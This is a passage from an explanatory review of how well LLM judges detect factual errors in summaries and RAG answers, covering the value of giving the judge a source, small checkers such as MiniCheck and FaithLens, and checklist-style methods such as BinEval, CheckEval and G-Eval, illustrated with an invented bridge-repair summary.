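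The example of the second-floor extension shows why a stronger model can't make up for a missing source. The reply that the passages don't give the cost is right if none of them mentions cost and wrong if one gives a price range. A judge that reads only the reply has the same input in both cases, so it can't tell them apart, however capable it is. When Kumar and colleagues added the real passages, the same judge flagged the reply and quoted the price range from the first passage.

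The judge's own knowledge can sometimes fill in for a missing source, which is probably why scores without one are a little above 0.5. But this knowledge can also mislead, as Kumar and colleagues found using questions from HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct texts with versions containing made-up errors. Gemini flagged 20% of the correct answers when it saw only the answer, 54% when it also saw the question, and 15% when it was given a passage with the relevant facts as well. They suspect that seeing the question prompted the judge to answer it itself and mark down anything different. The prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation isn't certain, but the result fits the idea that judges are more reliable when they can check a text against a source instead of relying on memory.

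Kumar and colleagues tested whether the source helps most with errors that a reader can't see in the text alone. Before scoring, they rated 49 types of error from four datasets by how much of the evidence for each lay outside the text. Providing the source raised the share of errors found by 21 percentage points on average when all the evidence lay outside the text, but lowered it by 10 points when all the evidence lay inside. The rank correlation between the rating and the change in the share found was 0.65. It fell to 0.58 after excluding two sets of translations from English, where judges found fewer errors when they could see the original.

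They also tried to help the judge when it had no source by adding a check for contradictions within the answer, but the share of errors the judge found fell from 65% to 30%. Such a check can miss a false statement about the bridge closing, because the statement may not contradict anything else in the summary.

These mistakes can end up in the text when a system revises it in response to a judge. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had answered 77% of 300 HaluEval questions correctly. After it revised its answers using reports from Gemini, 73% were correct when Gemini did not have the source and 78% when it did. A bare instruction to revise gave 74%, so most of the drop without the source may have come from revision itself. The source made a much larger difference with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, where accuracy fell by 7 points without it and rose by 16 points with it.

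All three authors work at a company, Hosho. They wrote down 83 testable predictions before the experiments and tested 81 of them. Of those, 50 went in the predicted direction, but only 32 met the threshold they had set. Outsiders can't verify that the predictions came first, because the record was in a private repository with no independent timestamp. Most of the numerical predictions they derived from a cybernetic theory of regulation failed. The predictions about judges with and without the source on LLM-AggreFact, and about F1 on RAGTruth, all met their thresholds.

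### How much of the source a judge needs

The recall figures in the team's other RAGTruth experiments need more caution. A small language model decided whether each of the judge's complaints matched an error the annotators had marked, and no person checked its decisions. By this measure, Gemini's recall in the largest comparison rose from 65% without the source to 91% with it. When the researchers instead counted any overlap between the quoted and marked words, recall was 95% without the source and 92% with it. Without the source, the judge quoted so much of each answer that its quotes usually overlapped the error anyway. False alarms are therefore as important as recall in the results that follow.

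On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. Gemini still found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because the judge also did well on recall when it had only the *other* 89%. It still found 87% of the errors. The false alarms show what the closest sentences contribute:

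| What Gemini saw | Errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| The closest 11% | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Everything except that 11% | 87.0% | Nearly three times as many as with the whole source |

A judge tends to flag claims it can't find support for, including correct ones as well as real errors. The source sentences closest to a claim mainly help the judge recognise when the claim is correct.

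The same thing happened on FRANK, the news-summary dataset that Pagnoni and colleagues built. Without the article, Gemini found 93% of the faulty sentences but also flagged 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it found slightly fewer of the faulty sentences but flagged only 31% of the correct ones.

A wrong source can be worse than none. Compared with giving no source, attaching passages from a different RAGTruth item raised recall from 61% to 76%, but it also raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the right passages, recall was 92% and false alarms were 7.5 per error-free answer. Irrelevant text did much less harm when the right source was also there. Adding ten unrelated documents lowered recall by 5 points.

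### Why a reference summary can mislead the judge

Many evaluation datasets include a reference summary written by a person. Giving Gemini this summary as extra input made it a much worse judge on FRANK.

| What Gemini saw besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.565 | 80% |
| The reference | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and the reference | 0.618 | 70% |

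The article had raised precision, the share of flagged sentences that really were faulty. Adding the reference removed 82% of that gain, and two repeat runs gave similar results.

The likely reason is that a reference is only one of many acceptable summaries. Suppose the reference for the bridge article is "The council has approved a £2.1 million bridge repair." A generated summary that mentions Ahmed's vote is correct, but a judge that looks for the vote in the reference won't find it. Oddly, the judge kept making this mistake even when it was also given the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relies on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article, but they didn't test that explanation.

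A reference answer helped more than a supporting passage when a question had only one correct answer. On HaluEval questions, Gemini's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer and 0.852 with the passage. Some of this advantage is built in, because a correct answer often just repeats the reference. But Gemini also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the passage (85%).

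Asking for citations was an easy way to reduce false alarms. When the researchers numbered the source sentences and told Gemini to cite one for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and recall fell by half a point. This 14% reduction was smaller than the 25% they had predicted. An instruction like this also needs an option for claims such as "Bristol", which are a problem because the source has no sentence about them to cite.

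When the judge restated the source before giving its verdict, its accuracy on HaluEval summaries fell from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were accurate.

### Is checking easier than writing?

In *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026), two models answered questions from a passage and then judged their own answers with the passage supplied. They were more accurate at answering than at judging on three of the four question sets. The exception was MuSiQue, where a question takes several steps of reasoning. Most of these results go against a broader argument often made for LLM judges, that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

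This is a demanding comparison for the judge. If judging accuracy is the share of right verdicts on those same answers, a judge that accepts everything scores as well as the model did at answering. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge rejects 80% of the wrong answers and accepts 85% of the right ones, the judge's accuracy is 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.845. That is lower than the model's 0.9, even though the judge is useful. If the model had answered only half the questions correctly, the same judge would score 0.825, well above the model's 0.5. That may be why MuSiQue was the exception, if its questions were the hardest to answer.

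A model judging its own answers is also at a disadvantage, because if it misread the passage when answering, it may well misread it the same way when checking. A different model may not make the same mistake, so we can't infer from these results how well a judge will do on another model's text. The results also don't conflict with Kumar and colleagues' findings, since a source can make judging much easier without making it easier than writing.

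Bandyopadhyay also found that the models gave three to five times less attention to the passage when judging than when answering, and hardly any to the answer they were judging. Attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses, and the study covered only two models. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a judge will read a source carefully just because the source is in the prompt.

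Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) cites one study that found a strong correlation between answering and judging ability and another that argued the two need not go together. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß) found that many models were much better at judging whether language suited a situation than at producing suitable language. These results don't support a general rule reliable enough to justify using a judge, so a developer should measure the judge on the task itself.

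### How small a checker can be

If the task is mostly comparison, a small model might be able to do it. *MiniCheck* showed in 2024 that it could for single claims, given the right training examples. Existing entailment datasets rarely required a model to check several facts in one claim or combine evidence from several sentences, so *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 in two ways to help create examples that did.

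One method starts with a claim and builds documents around it. Take the invented claim "Ahmed voted against the repair and the contractor withdrew."

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into two facts, one about Ahmed and one about the contractor.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined. For Ahmed, these could be "Every councillor from the north ward voted against the repair" and "Ahmed is a councillor from the north ward."
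3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes the content of all four sentences. This document supports the claim.
4. The researchers remove one sentence, such as the one about Ahmed's ward, and GPT-4 writes a new document from the other three. GPT-4 also checks that what remains doesn't support the missing fact.

The new document looks much like the old one but doesn't show how Ahmed voted, so it no longer supports the full claim. It still supports the shorter claim that the contractor withdrew. A model trained on such examples has to check each fact rather than rely on the claim and the document sharing a topic or many words.

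The other method starts with real documents, because text written by GPT-4 may differ from what a checker will see in use. The researchers cut each document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarised each part in one sentence. They assumed these summaries were correct. They then deleted one sentence at a time from a part and checked which facts in its summary the remaining text still supported. They also paired each summary with the other two parts, which sometimes supported the same facts in different words.

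The two methods produced about 14,000 training examples. The researchers added 21,000 difficult examples from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset, and trained Flan-T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters. This is the model that nearly matched GPT-4, scoring 74.7 on LLM-AggreFact's original ten datasets. The kind of training example mattered more than the number. The same base model scored 61.4 when trained only on ANLI, with 163,000 examples, and AlignScore, an earlier small checker trained on 4.7 million examples, scored 70.4.

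At 2024 prices, checking the roughly 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4, which is the source of the 1/400 figure. The ratio depends heavily on the LLM. GPT-3.5 cost $4.75, only 20 times as much as MiniCheck, though it scored five points lower. Some of MiniCheck's ability also came from GPT-4, which wrote much of its training data.

### Newer small checkers against LLM judges

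Since then, both small checkers and LLMs have improved. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that explains each verdict. They started with explanations written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and kept a varied set of those that came with the right verdict and made the correct label easier for a small model to predict. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for correct verdicts and for explanations that helped an untrained 8-billion-parameter model reach them.

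The FaithLens paper reports that its model beat GPT-5.2 and OpenAI's o3 on average across 12 datasets, eleven of them from LLM-AggreFact. On the same datasets, GPT-4o averaged 76.1, o3 82.1 and GPT-4.1 83.0. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 76.8 without reasoning and 84.4 with it, so whether a small checker beats an LLM can depend on how the researchers ran the LLM.

*InFi-Check* (2026), which compared small checkers with LLMs on six datasets with yes/no labels, found a clearer advantage for LLMs on some texts. On meeting summaries, GPT-5 had a macro F1 of 87.6, against 78.5 for the better of the paper's own two 8-billion-parameter checkers and 77.8 for MiniCheck (Wizwand, *Binary Fact-checking on MeetingBank*). The gap almost disappeared on REVEAL, which contains individual steps of reasoning. There, GPT-5 scored 93.7, AlignScore, with only 355 million parameters, tied with o3 at 92.2, and MiniCheck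 scored 91.0 (Wizwand, *Binary Fact-checking on REVEAL*).

The FaithLens and InFi-Check papers report identical scores for GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these two datasets, so they aren't independent evidence about the LLMs. Incorrect labels can also make small checkers look better than they are. MiniCheck, for example, ranked lower after Seo and colleagues corrected the labels. Small models are good enough for checking many single claims, especially when cost matters, but the evidence doesn't show that they can replace a strong LLM on every kind of text.

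### A checker that writes no text

Kumar and colleagues tested a judge with no generative model. They used DeBERTa-v3-large, an entailment model, to compare claims with sentences in the source. From the results, a program built a graph linking each claim to any evidence that supported or contradicted it, then looked for patterns that indicated an error, such as a claim with no support.

On 390 RAGTruth answers, the graph found 92.7% of the errors and Gemini found 91.5%. The graph also raised fewer false alarms, 5.6 per error-free answer against Gemini's 7.5. It did better than Gemini on descriptions written from business data and worse on answers to questions. Without the graph, the entailment model found only 64% of the errors. It gave even claims with errors a high probability of support, with a median of 0.986, against 0.995 for claims without errors. The recall figures again depend on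 the small language model that matched complaints to errors.

The graph failed when a text paraphrased its source, because the entailment model treated rewording as lack of support. On 200 pairs of HaluEval summaries, it flagged 96% of the faulty summaries but also 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. On the LLM-AggreFact sample, the graph scored 0.621, below the 0.75 published for MiniCheck.

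Small size alone doesn't explain this failure. *MiniCheck* also reports a score of 72.6 on the original ten datasets for a version built on DeBERTa-v3-large, the same base model that the graph used. The test samples differ, so the ten-point gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a small model can learn to recognise a paraphrase if its training includes claims worded differently from their sources.

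## Splitting the judgement into yes/no questions

MiniCheck and similar small checkers judge one claim at a time. An LLM judge can also work in small steps by splitting its judgement into yes/no questions. Most papers call this decomposition. *Ask, Don't Judge* (Cho, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) reports that its splitting method, BinEval, does especially well on factual consistency. Splitting seems to help, but less than the headline comparisons suggest, because those comparisons usually change the judge as well as the questions.

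### Where the questions come from

Some methods derive their questions from the criterion and ask the same ones about every text. UniEval, from 2022, asks just one question per quality. According to *UniEval*, a page of research notes by NotesByLex, a small model answers a question such as "Is this a coherent summary?", and the probability it gives to "Yes" is the score. For the bridge summary, the question would be whether it is consistent with the article, and the result would be a single number, perhaps 0.2, that doesn't show which claim is inconsistent.

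CheckEval and BinEval use many questions for each quality. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) began with three for consistency: whether the summary represents the facts accurately, avoids new information, and preserves the source's purpose. The bridge summary fails the first because it gets the closure and the order of events wrong, and the second because it adds "Bristol". It arguably preserves the purpose, so it scores 1/3.

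FActScore (2023) and the methods that followed it derive their questions from the text instead. A model splits the text into claims, and a judge decides whether the source supports each one. The bridge summary's seven claims become seven questions, four get a yes, and the score is 4/7. Each claim has to make sense by itself because the judge sees it without the other claims. The prompt in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) therefore forbids words such as "it" and "this", so "It will close for six weeks" would have to become "The bridge will close for six weeks".

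The QAGS metric, released in 2020 with the dataset of the same name, uses open questions. One model writes questions about the summary, and another answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article. The score depends on how well the answers match.

| Question about the bridge summary | Answer from the summary | Answer from the article | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much will the repair cost? | £2.1 million | £2.1 million | Yes |
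| Who voted against it? | Ahmed | Ahmed | Yes |
| Which city's council approved it? | Bristol | None | No |
| What will close for six weeks? | The bridge | One lane | No |
| What had the contractor done before the approval? | Withdrawn | None | No |

The result depends on which questions the model writes. If it wrote "What did the contractor do?" instead of the last question, both answers would be "withdrew" and the wrong order would go unnoticed.

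*Cross-Examination Framework* (Raha, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer version of this idea. An LLM writes questions about each text to which the answer in that text is "yes", then answers them from the other text with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The question "Is the council Bristol's?", written from the summary, would get "I don't know" from the article, which counts as a sign of invented content. The question "Will one lane close for six weeks?", written from the article, would get "no" from the summary, which counts as a contradiction.

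In a test on news summaries from FRANK, the method caught 86% of entity errors, such as the one about the closure, and 87% of errors that introduced material from outside the article, such as "Bristol". It caught only 7 of the 17 discourse link errors, the category that includes the wrong "after". The sample is small, but the result makes sense because a question about one fact often doesn't test how that fact relates to another.

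### BinEval step by step

BinEval generates its questions from the task prompt. The steps below follow NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, with invented examples for the bridge summary.

1. The developer supplies the task prompt, such as "Summarise this article in three sentences, using only what it supports."
2. An LLM turns the prompt into explicit requirements, such as "Dates and amounts match the article" and "Events appear in the right order". The instruction for doing this, called the meta-prompt, stays the same for every task.
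3. The LLM turns each requirement into yes/no questions and groups them by quality, such as consistency or fluency.
4. A judge reads the source and the summary and answers each question independently.
5. The score for a quality is the share of its questions that the judge answered "yes".

In symbols, if *Q* is the set of questions for a quality and *f*(*x*, *y*, *q*) is 1 when the judge answers "yes" to question *q* about source *x* and text *y*, the score is

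S(x, y) = (1/|Q|) × Σ f(x, y, q), summed over every q in Q.

Suppose BinEval wrote these five questions about consistency:

| Question | Right answer for the bridge summary |
|---|---|
| Do all dates and amounts match the article? | Yes |
| Does the summary report people's positions correctly? | Yes |
| Does every place name appear in the article? | No |
| Are the events in the right order? | No |
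| Does the summary avoid facts from outside the article? | No |

The summary scores 2/5, or 0.4, which becomes 0.4 × 4 + 1 = 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. It loses two questions for "Bristol" and none for the closure error, because no question covers what will close. The score also counts questions rather than claims, so one wrong date lowers it as much as ten wrong dates would.

The quality of the questions therefore matters a lot. Lee and colleagues wrote CheckEval's first questions by hand because they found that LLMs working alone often strayed from the benchmark's definitions, for example by mixing up coherence and fluency. GPT-4o then expanded the list with questions from new angles and more specific versions of the existing ones, and filtered out overlapping or off-topic questions.

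Even a handwritten checklist can leave out what it is meant to check. In one dialogue dataset, each reply comes with a fact it should draw on, but none of CheckEval's five starting questions for "groundedness" mentions that fact. For all three of the largest open judges, groundedness scores matched human ratings less closely with the checklist than when the judge gave a single score. Llama 3.1 70B's Spearman correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.47 with the checklist.

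*SESSE* (2026) bases its questions on a judge's mistakes. The judge first compares pairs of responses that people have already labelled, and an LLM then writes questions about the cases the judge got wrong. The judge can also answer that a question doesn't apply, and SESSE leaves that answer out of the count. BinEval allows only "yes" and "no", so a summary with no quotations would probably get an undeserved "yes" on a question about quotations.

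### BinEval's lead over G-Eval

The main alternative to BinEval is G-Eval, which gives each quality of a text a single score. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) give an LLM the task and a definition of the quality, and have it write out evaluation steps, follow them and return a rating, for example from 1 to 5. The final score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers sampled 20 ratings and used the frequencies instead. Twelve 4s and eight 3s would give 3.6.

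The next table gives Pearson correlations with the human labels on the two parts of QAGS. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

| Method | What the judge does | CNN and Daily Mail | BBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS metric (2020) | Compares answers from both texts | 0.545 | 0.175 |
| UniEval (2022) | Answers one yes/no question | 0.682 | 0.461 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 (2023) | Gives one score | 0.631 | 0.558 |
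| CheckEval with GPT-4 Turbo | Answers a checklist | 0.716 | 0.592 |
| BinEval (2026) | Answers a checklist | 0.665 | 0.543 |

BinEval averages 0.604 over the two parts. The G-Eval paper reports an average of 0.599 for G-Eval, but its figures for the two parts average just under 0.595, so BinEval leads by 0.01 at most. It is ahead by 0.034 on the CNN part and behind by 0.015 on the BBC part. With fewer than 240 summaries in each part, a correlation near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04, so these results don't show that either method is better.

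UniEval beats BinEval on the CNN part with a single question and a far smaller model. BARTScore, which uses no questions and scores a text by how likely a language model is to generate it, scores higher still, at 0.735. The CNN summaries reuse much of the article's wording, which probably makes them easier for simple methods. On the BBC summaries, which reword more, BARTScore falls to 0.184. The BBC part is therefore the better test of how well a judge handles paraphrase, and BinEval doesn't have the top score there either.

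BinEval has a clearer lead on SummEval, where its Spearman correlation averages 0.563 over the four qualities, against 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4. NotesByLex reports that BinEval's largest gain was on consistency and that G-Eval stayed ahead on relevance. But BinEval used Claude, so the two results differ in judge model as well as method. Jev, the decision model from the LLM-AggreFact comparisons, averaged 0.541 in *RubriX* with one question per quality. A recent judge can therefore achieve more than half of BinEval's gain over G-Eval without splitting the task.

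G-Eval's scores also depend on the judge model. When Lee and colleagues reran it with GPT-4 Turbo, its correlation with SummEval's consistency ratings was 0.650, compared with 0.507 for GPT-4 in the original paper. This difference is much bigger than most of the gains researchers attribute to splitting the judgement, though some of it may come from how the two teams calculated the correlation.

### The same judges with and without a checklist

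Measuring the effect of splitting requires keeping the judge the same. Lee and colleagues used each of 12 LLMs, from 7-billion-parameter open models to GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge with both G-Eval and CheckEval. The averages and medians below are calculated from their results. The QAGS rows use Pearson's correlation and the SummEval rows use Spearman's.

| Test | G-Eval, mean of 12 judges | CheckEval, mean of 12 judges | Median change | Judges that improved |
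|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS, CNN and Daily Mail | 0.526 | 0.669 | +0.12 | 11 |
| QAGS, BBC | 0.393 | 0.501 | +0.02 | 8 |
| SummEval, consistency | 0.476 | 0.513 | −0.01 | 5 |
| SummEval, relevance | 0.447 | 0.448 | −0.02 | 3 |
| SummEval, coherence | 0.440 | 0.568 | +0.10 | 12 |
| SummEval, fluency | 0.232 | 0.394 | +0.13 | 11 |

The checklist helped nearly every judge on the CNN summaries but did little for the typical judge on the BBC ones. The mean gain on the BBC part is much larger than the median because a few judges did extremely badly with G-Eval. GPT-4o's correlation, for example, was 0.06 using G-Eval and 0.54 using the checklist. GPT-4o can judge consistency well without a checklist, since it reached a balanced accuracy of 81% with a plain prompt in Hsiao's test, so the 0.06 more likely reflects a problem with the G-Eval prompt or with reading the model's output, which the checklist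 avoided.

The difference between the CNN and BBC results probably comes largely from the scale of the scores. Lee and colleagues ran G-Eval on QAGS with only 0 and 1 as possible scores. The human score for a CNN summary is the share of its sentences that workers judged supported, so it can fall between 0 and 1. A judge that returns only 0 or 1 can't distinguish a summary with one bad sentence from a summary with three, but a judge with a checklist can. The BBC summaries have only one sentence each, so their human labels are also 0 or 1. The finer scale loses this advantage there, and most of the typical gain disappears.

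A single question can also produce a fine-grained score if that score is the probability of "yes". *RubriX* tests this with Qwen3-8B, an ordinary small LLM, and the question "Is the summary factually supported by the article?" Its Spearman correlation was 0.656 on the CNN summaries and 0.576 on the BBC ones. The 12 judges in *CheckEval* averaged 0.654 and 0.490 with their checklists. Qwen3-8B is newer than those judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, but it shows that a judge can reach such correlations without splitting the judgement.

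On SummEval's consistency ratings, only five of the 12 judges improved, which is hard to reconcile with BinEval's largest gain being on consistency. The fine scale may hurt here, because with 29 questions, one mistaken "no" puts a flawless summary below others that the experts rated equally.

More computation doesn't seem to explain the gains that did occur. SEEval, in which the judge explains its reasoning before giving one score, let its judges write up to 500 tokens, compared with 200 for CheckEval. Yet SEEval averaged 0.41 over SummEval's four qualities, while CheckEval averaged 0.48 and G-Eval 0.40.

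Checklists also made the judges agree more with one another. Across SummEval's four qualities, their average kappa was 0.19 with G-Eval and 0.48 with the checklist. When Lee and colleagues converted the G-Eval ratings to pass or fail, kappa rose to 0.28, so the yes/no format accounts for about a third of the improvement. On QAGS, the checklist raised kappa much less, from 0.36 to 0.41 for CNN and from 0.29 to 0.34 for BBC.

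Agreement on a checklist can be misleading, though. If every judge answers "yes" to one question and "no" to another for every summary, kappa is high but the answers don't separate good summaries from bad. A carefully answered checklist also doesn't fully reproduce the experts' ratings. When three people applied the checklist to 20 SummEval summaries, their scores correlated at 0.69 with the original ratings.

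### A test with planted errors

Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2025), in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?*, tested claim-by-claim splitting. They took 100 questions with known answers and had an LLM write five versions of each answer, ranging from a correct paraphrase to one with many errors. In one example, the version with the mildest error dates the Declaration of Independence to 5 August 1776, while the last version dates it to 1781 and has the colonies escaping Spanish rule.

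A good score should fall steadily as errors accumulate in an answer. Gharsallah and colleagues found that a claim-based score from RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating answers, tracked accumulating errors better than LLM judges that rated the whole answer. RAGAS splits the generated answer and the correct answer into claims and checks the two sets against each other.

The whole-answer judges ranked the damaged versions fairly well. Llama 3.3 70B's scores had a Kendall correlation of −0.86 with the level of damage. Kendall's correlation compares the order of every pair, and −1 would mean a perfect ranking. The model's Pearson correlation was weaker, at −0.74, so it usually ranked the versions correctly but didn't lower its score by an even amount with each increase in damage.

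The test favours claim-based scoring, because each version contains more false details than the last and the score depends on how many claims fail. A judge following the strict rule could reasonably fail every version after the first. RAGAS also uses GPT-4o by default, so a stronger model may explain some of its advantage over the open judges. Answers were checked against a reference answer, not a source, so a true detail missing from the reference could count against an answer that included it.

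### How many questions are enough

Most of CheckEval's benefit came from a few well-chosen questions. Its full list for SummEval has 113 questions, 29 of them on consistency, while the original handwritten list had 15, three of them on consistency. Removing the questions that GPT-4o added lowered the average correlation only from 0.48 to 0.46 on SummEval and from 0.55 to 0.53 on the dialogue dataset.

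A score based on very few questions can still be unstable. Using English-to-Japanese translations, Raha and colleagues measured the variance of their consistency score, which runs from 0 to 100, for different numbers of questions. The figures below are those variances.

| Questions | Original translations | Translations by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46.4 | 145.1 |
| 5 | 19.2 | 120.0 |
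| 10 | 9.8 | 15.2 |
| 20 | 9.2 | 15.8 |

Ten questions gave much steadier scores than three or five, and using 20 hardly helped further. The right number may differ for summaries, especially long ones. A steady score can also still be wrong. If a method asks one question per claim, the number of questions depends on how many claims the text makes.

Asking questions one at a time may not matter much. Lee and colleagues found no noticeable difference between separate prompts and a single prompt containing several questions, so they used the cheaper combined prompt. This was only a pilot, but it suggests that the benefit comes from having the questions rather than from answering them separately.

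### Why smaller questions might help

*Prosa* (2026), a study of rubric-based judging, argues that giving a single overall score takes a strong model because the judge must weigh many things at once. A yes/no verdict on one criterion is simpler. If so, weak judges should gain most from splitting. On QAGS, the 12 judges' average Pearson correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.61 using G-Eval and from 0.49 to 0.67 using the checklist, so the lowest correlation rose far more than the highest.

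This fits the argument only in part, because the judges that gained most weren't always the small ones. GPT-4o gained 0.44 on average, while Gemma 2 9B lost 0.11. A judge that does badly with one prompt also has more room to improve with any other. Some questions, such as the one about the order of events, stay hard however narrow they are.

Splitting the judgement gives the judge an explicit list of things to check. A judge asked for one verdict might check the names and amounts in the bridge summary but not the order of events, and a question about the order makes it check that too. NotesByLex suggests that this is one reason splitting works, but none of these experiments tested it directly by comparing how many errors of each type a judge finds with and without a matching question.

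The indirect evidence is mixed. A list of 113 questions did little better than a list of 15, so adding more specific checks helps only slightly. Telling the judge clearly what to look for does seem to matter. In the G-Eval paper, removing the description from GPT-4's prompt reduced its correlation on consistency from 0.507 to 0.421, while removing the written evaluation steps reduced it only to 0.493. A clear definition in an ordinary prompt may therefore provide part of a checklist's benefit.

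Good writing can make a false summary seem reliable. A question such as "Do all the dates match?" gives the judge less reason to consider the style. LLM judges appear to favour certain kinds of writing. Liu, Iter and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave higher average scores to summaries by GPT-3.5 than to summaries by people, even when human judges preferred the human ones.

However, that result concerns general quality, and the researchers did not check whether splitting removed the preference. The test with planted errors suggests that whole-answer judges were not responding mainly to fluency. All five versions of an answer were meant to be equally fluent, so scores based mainly on fluency would have barely moved, but Llama's scores closely tracked the damage. A proper test would put the same errors into polished and clumsy summaries and compare how much the style changes the verdicts of judges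 with and without a checklist.

**Averaging out noise.** A judge makes some mistakes at random, and an average over several answers is steadier than one answer. How much steadier depends on whether the mistakes are independent. Suppose each of *n* answers has an error with variance σ², and the errors on any two answers have a correlation of ρ. Adding up the *n* variances and the *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, then dividing by *n*², gives

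variance of the average = (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ten questions and independent errors, 10% of the variance of a single answer remains. With a correlation of 0.3, 37% remains.

| Questions | Variance left if ρ = 0 | Variance left if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% |
| 29 | 3% | 32% |
| No limit | 0% | 30% |

The 0.3 is only an illustration, but some correlation is likely because the same model answers every question from the same source. A judge that misreads "close one lane" as "close the bridge" may get every question about the closure wrong. Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias either. If the judge tends to answer "yes" when unsure, the average will be too high however many questions there are.

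The measurements by Raha and colleagues partly agree with this. On the original translations, the variance fell by 6% when the number of questions rose from 10 to 20, whereas independent errors would have halved it. The formula with ρ = 0.3 predicts a fall of about 9%. From 3 to 10 questions, though, the variance fell by 79%, and averaging alone can't explain a fall of more than 70% unless the errors are negatively correlated. Perhaps three questions miss so much of the text that the score depends heavily on which parts they happen to cover.

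Asking for the same overall score several times and averaging the answers achieves little. Repeated answers to one question tend to contain the same mistake, so ρ is close to 1. When Lee and colleagues averaged three G-Eval scores from Mistral-Large on the dialogue dataset, the correlation stayed at 0.64. In the original G-Eval paper, replacing the weighted average of 20 samples with a single rating reduced the correlation on SummEval's consistency from 0.507 to 0.501.

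A set of questions should work better if the questions fail for different reasons. *SESSE* therefore groups similar questions and picks the ones within each group that are least alike. Removing a few duplicates from an already long list makes little difference, however. Annotators found one or two overlapping questions per quality in CheckEval's lists, and the results barely changed when Lee and colleagues deleted them.

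### Why relevance gains less than consistency

Factual consistency is easy to split into yes/no questions because a judge that gets every claim right also gets the verdict on the whole text right.

Relevance depends on what the summary includes and what it leaves out. Each sentence of the bridge summary is about the repair, so each could pass a question about relevance. But to decide whether the summary covers the right things, the judge has to compare Ahmed's vote with everything else in the article, including points the summary omits. One of CheckEval's starting questions is whether the summary includes all the critical points of the source. This question has a yes/no answer, but it is hardly narrower than asking whether the summary is relevant.

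Other questions on the list are narrower but measure something other than relevance. One is whether the summary uses the same terminology as the source. A summary that copied three minor sentences from the article would pass, while one that put the main point in plain words might fail. In *CheckEval*, the 12 judges agreed with one another more on relevance than on any other quality, with a kappa of 0.76, but only three of them came closer to the experts' ratings by using the checklist. A possible explanation is that the judges gave consistent answers to questions that didn't capture what the experts meant by relevance.

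The experts also agreed least about relevance, which limits how well any method can match them. Better questions might help, but according to NotesByLex, revising BinEval's prompts based on its mistakes raised the correlation on the other three qualities and not on relevance. The gain on consistency was 0.136 when a stronger model provided the feedback.

The subjectivity of relevance can't be the whole explanation, because coherence is also subjective and all 12 judges in *CheckEval* did better on coherence with the checklist. The starting questions for coherence are about whether a summary stays on topic, follows a logical order and keeps a consistent point of view. A judge can answer most of these from the summary alone, without deciding which parts of the article matter most.

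## What is lost when a text is split into claims

With a checklist, the judge can reread the whole summary for every question. In claim-by-claim checking, the judge usually sees only the source and a list of claims extracted from the summary, so it can't find an error that the list leaves out.

For example, the first sentence of the bridge summary wrongly says that the council approved the repair after the contractor withdrew. A splitter could turn this into "The council approved the repair on 4 March" and "The contractor withdrew". The article supports both claims, and neither contains the false order of events. The earlier list of seven claims included the error only because it had a separate claim about the order. Without that claim, four of six claims pass instead of four of seven, and the summary's score rises from 0.57 to 0.67.

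Hu, Long and Wang (*Decomposition Dilemmas*, 2024) inspected texts that a checker judged correctly as a whole but incorrectly once they were split into claims, and found four kinds of splitting error. The examples here illustrate these errors with the bridge summary.

| Splitting error | What the splitter might write | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lost context | "The council approved the repair" and "The contractor withdrew" | The false order escapes |
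| Ambiguity | "Ahmed voted against it" | The judge must guess what "it" is |
| Changed meaning | "Ahmed voted against closing the bridge" | A supported claim becomes unsupported |
| Too many pieces | "There is a bridge" and "There is a council" | Trivial claims pass and raise the score |

Some of these losses come from the splitting prompt. The one in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) has the model keep dates, negation and temporal scope but leave out discourse markers and hedges. The word "after" could reasonably count as either temporal scope or a discourse marker, so a model might drop it. If a summary said that the bridge "may close", removing the hedge would make the claim firmer than the writer intended.

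A splitter may also correct an error without anyone noticing, for example by writing "One lane will close" if it has seen the article. Oukelmoun and colleagues guard against this by telling the splitter to copy claims word for word, but copying also preserves unclear pronouns such as "it".

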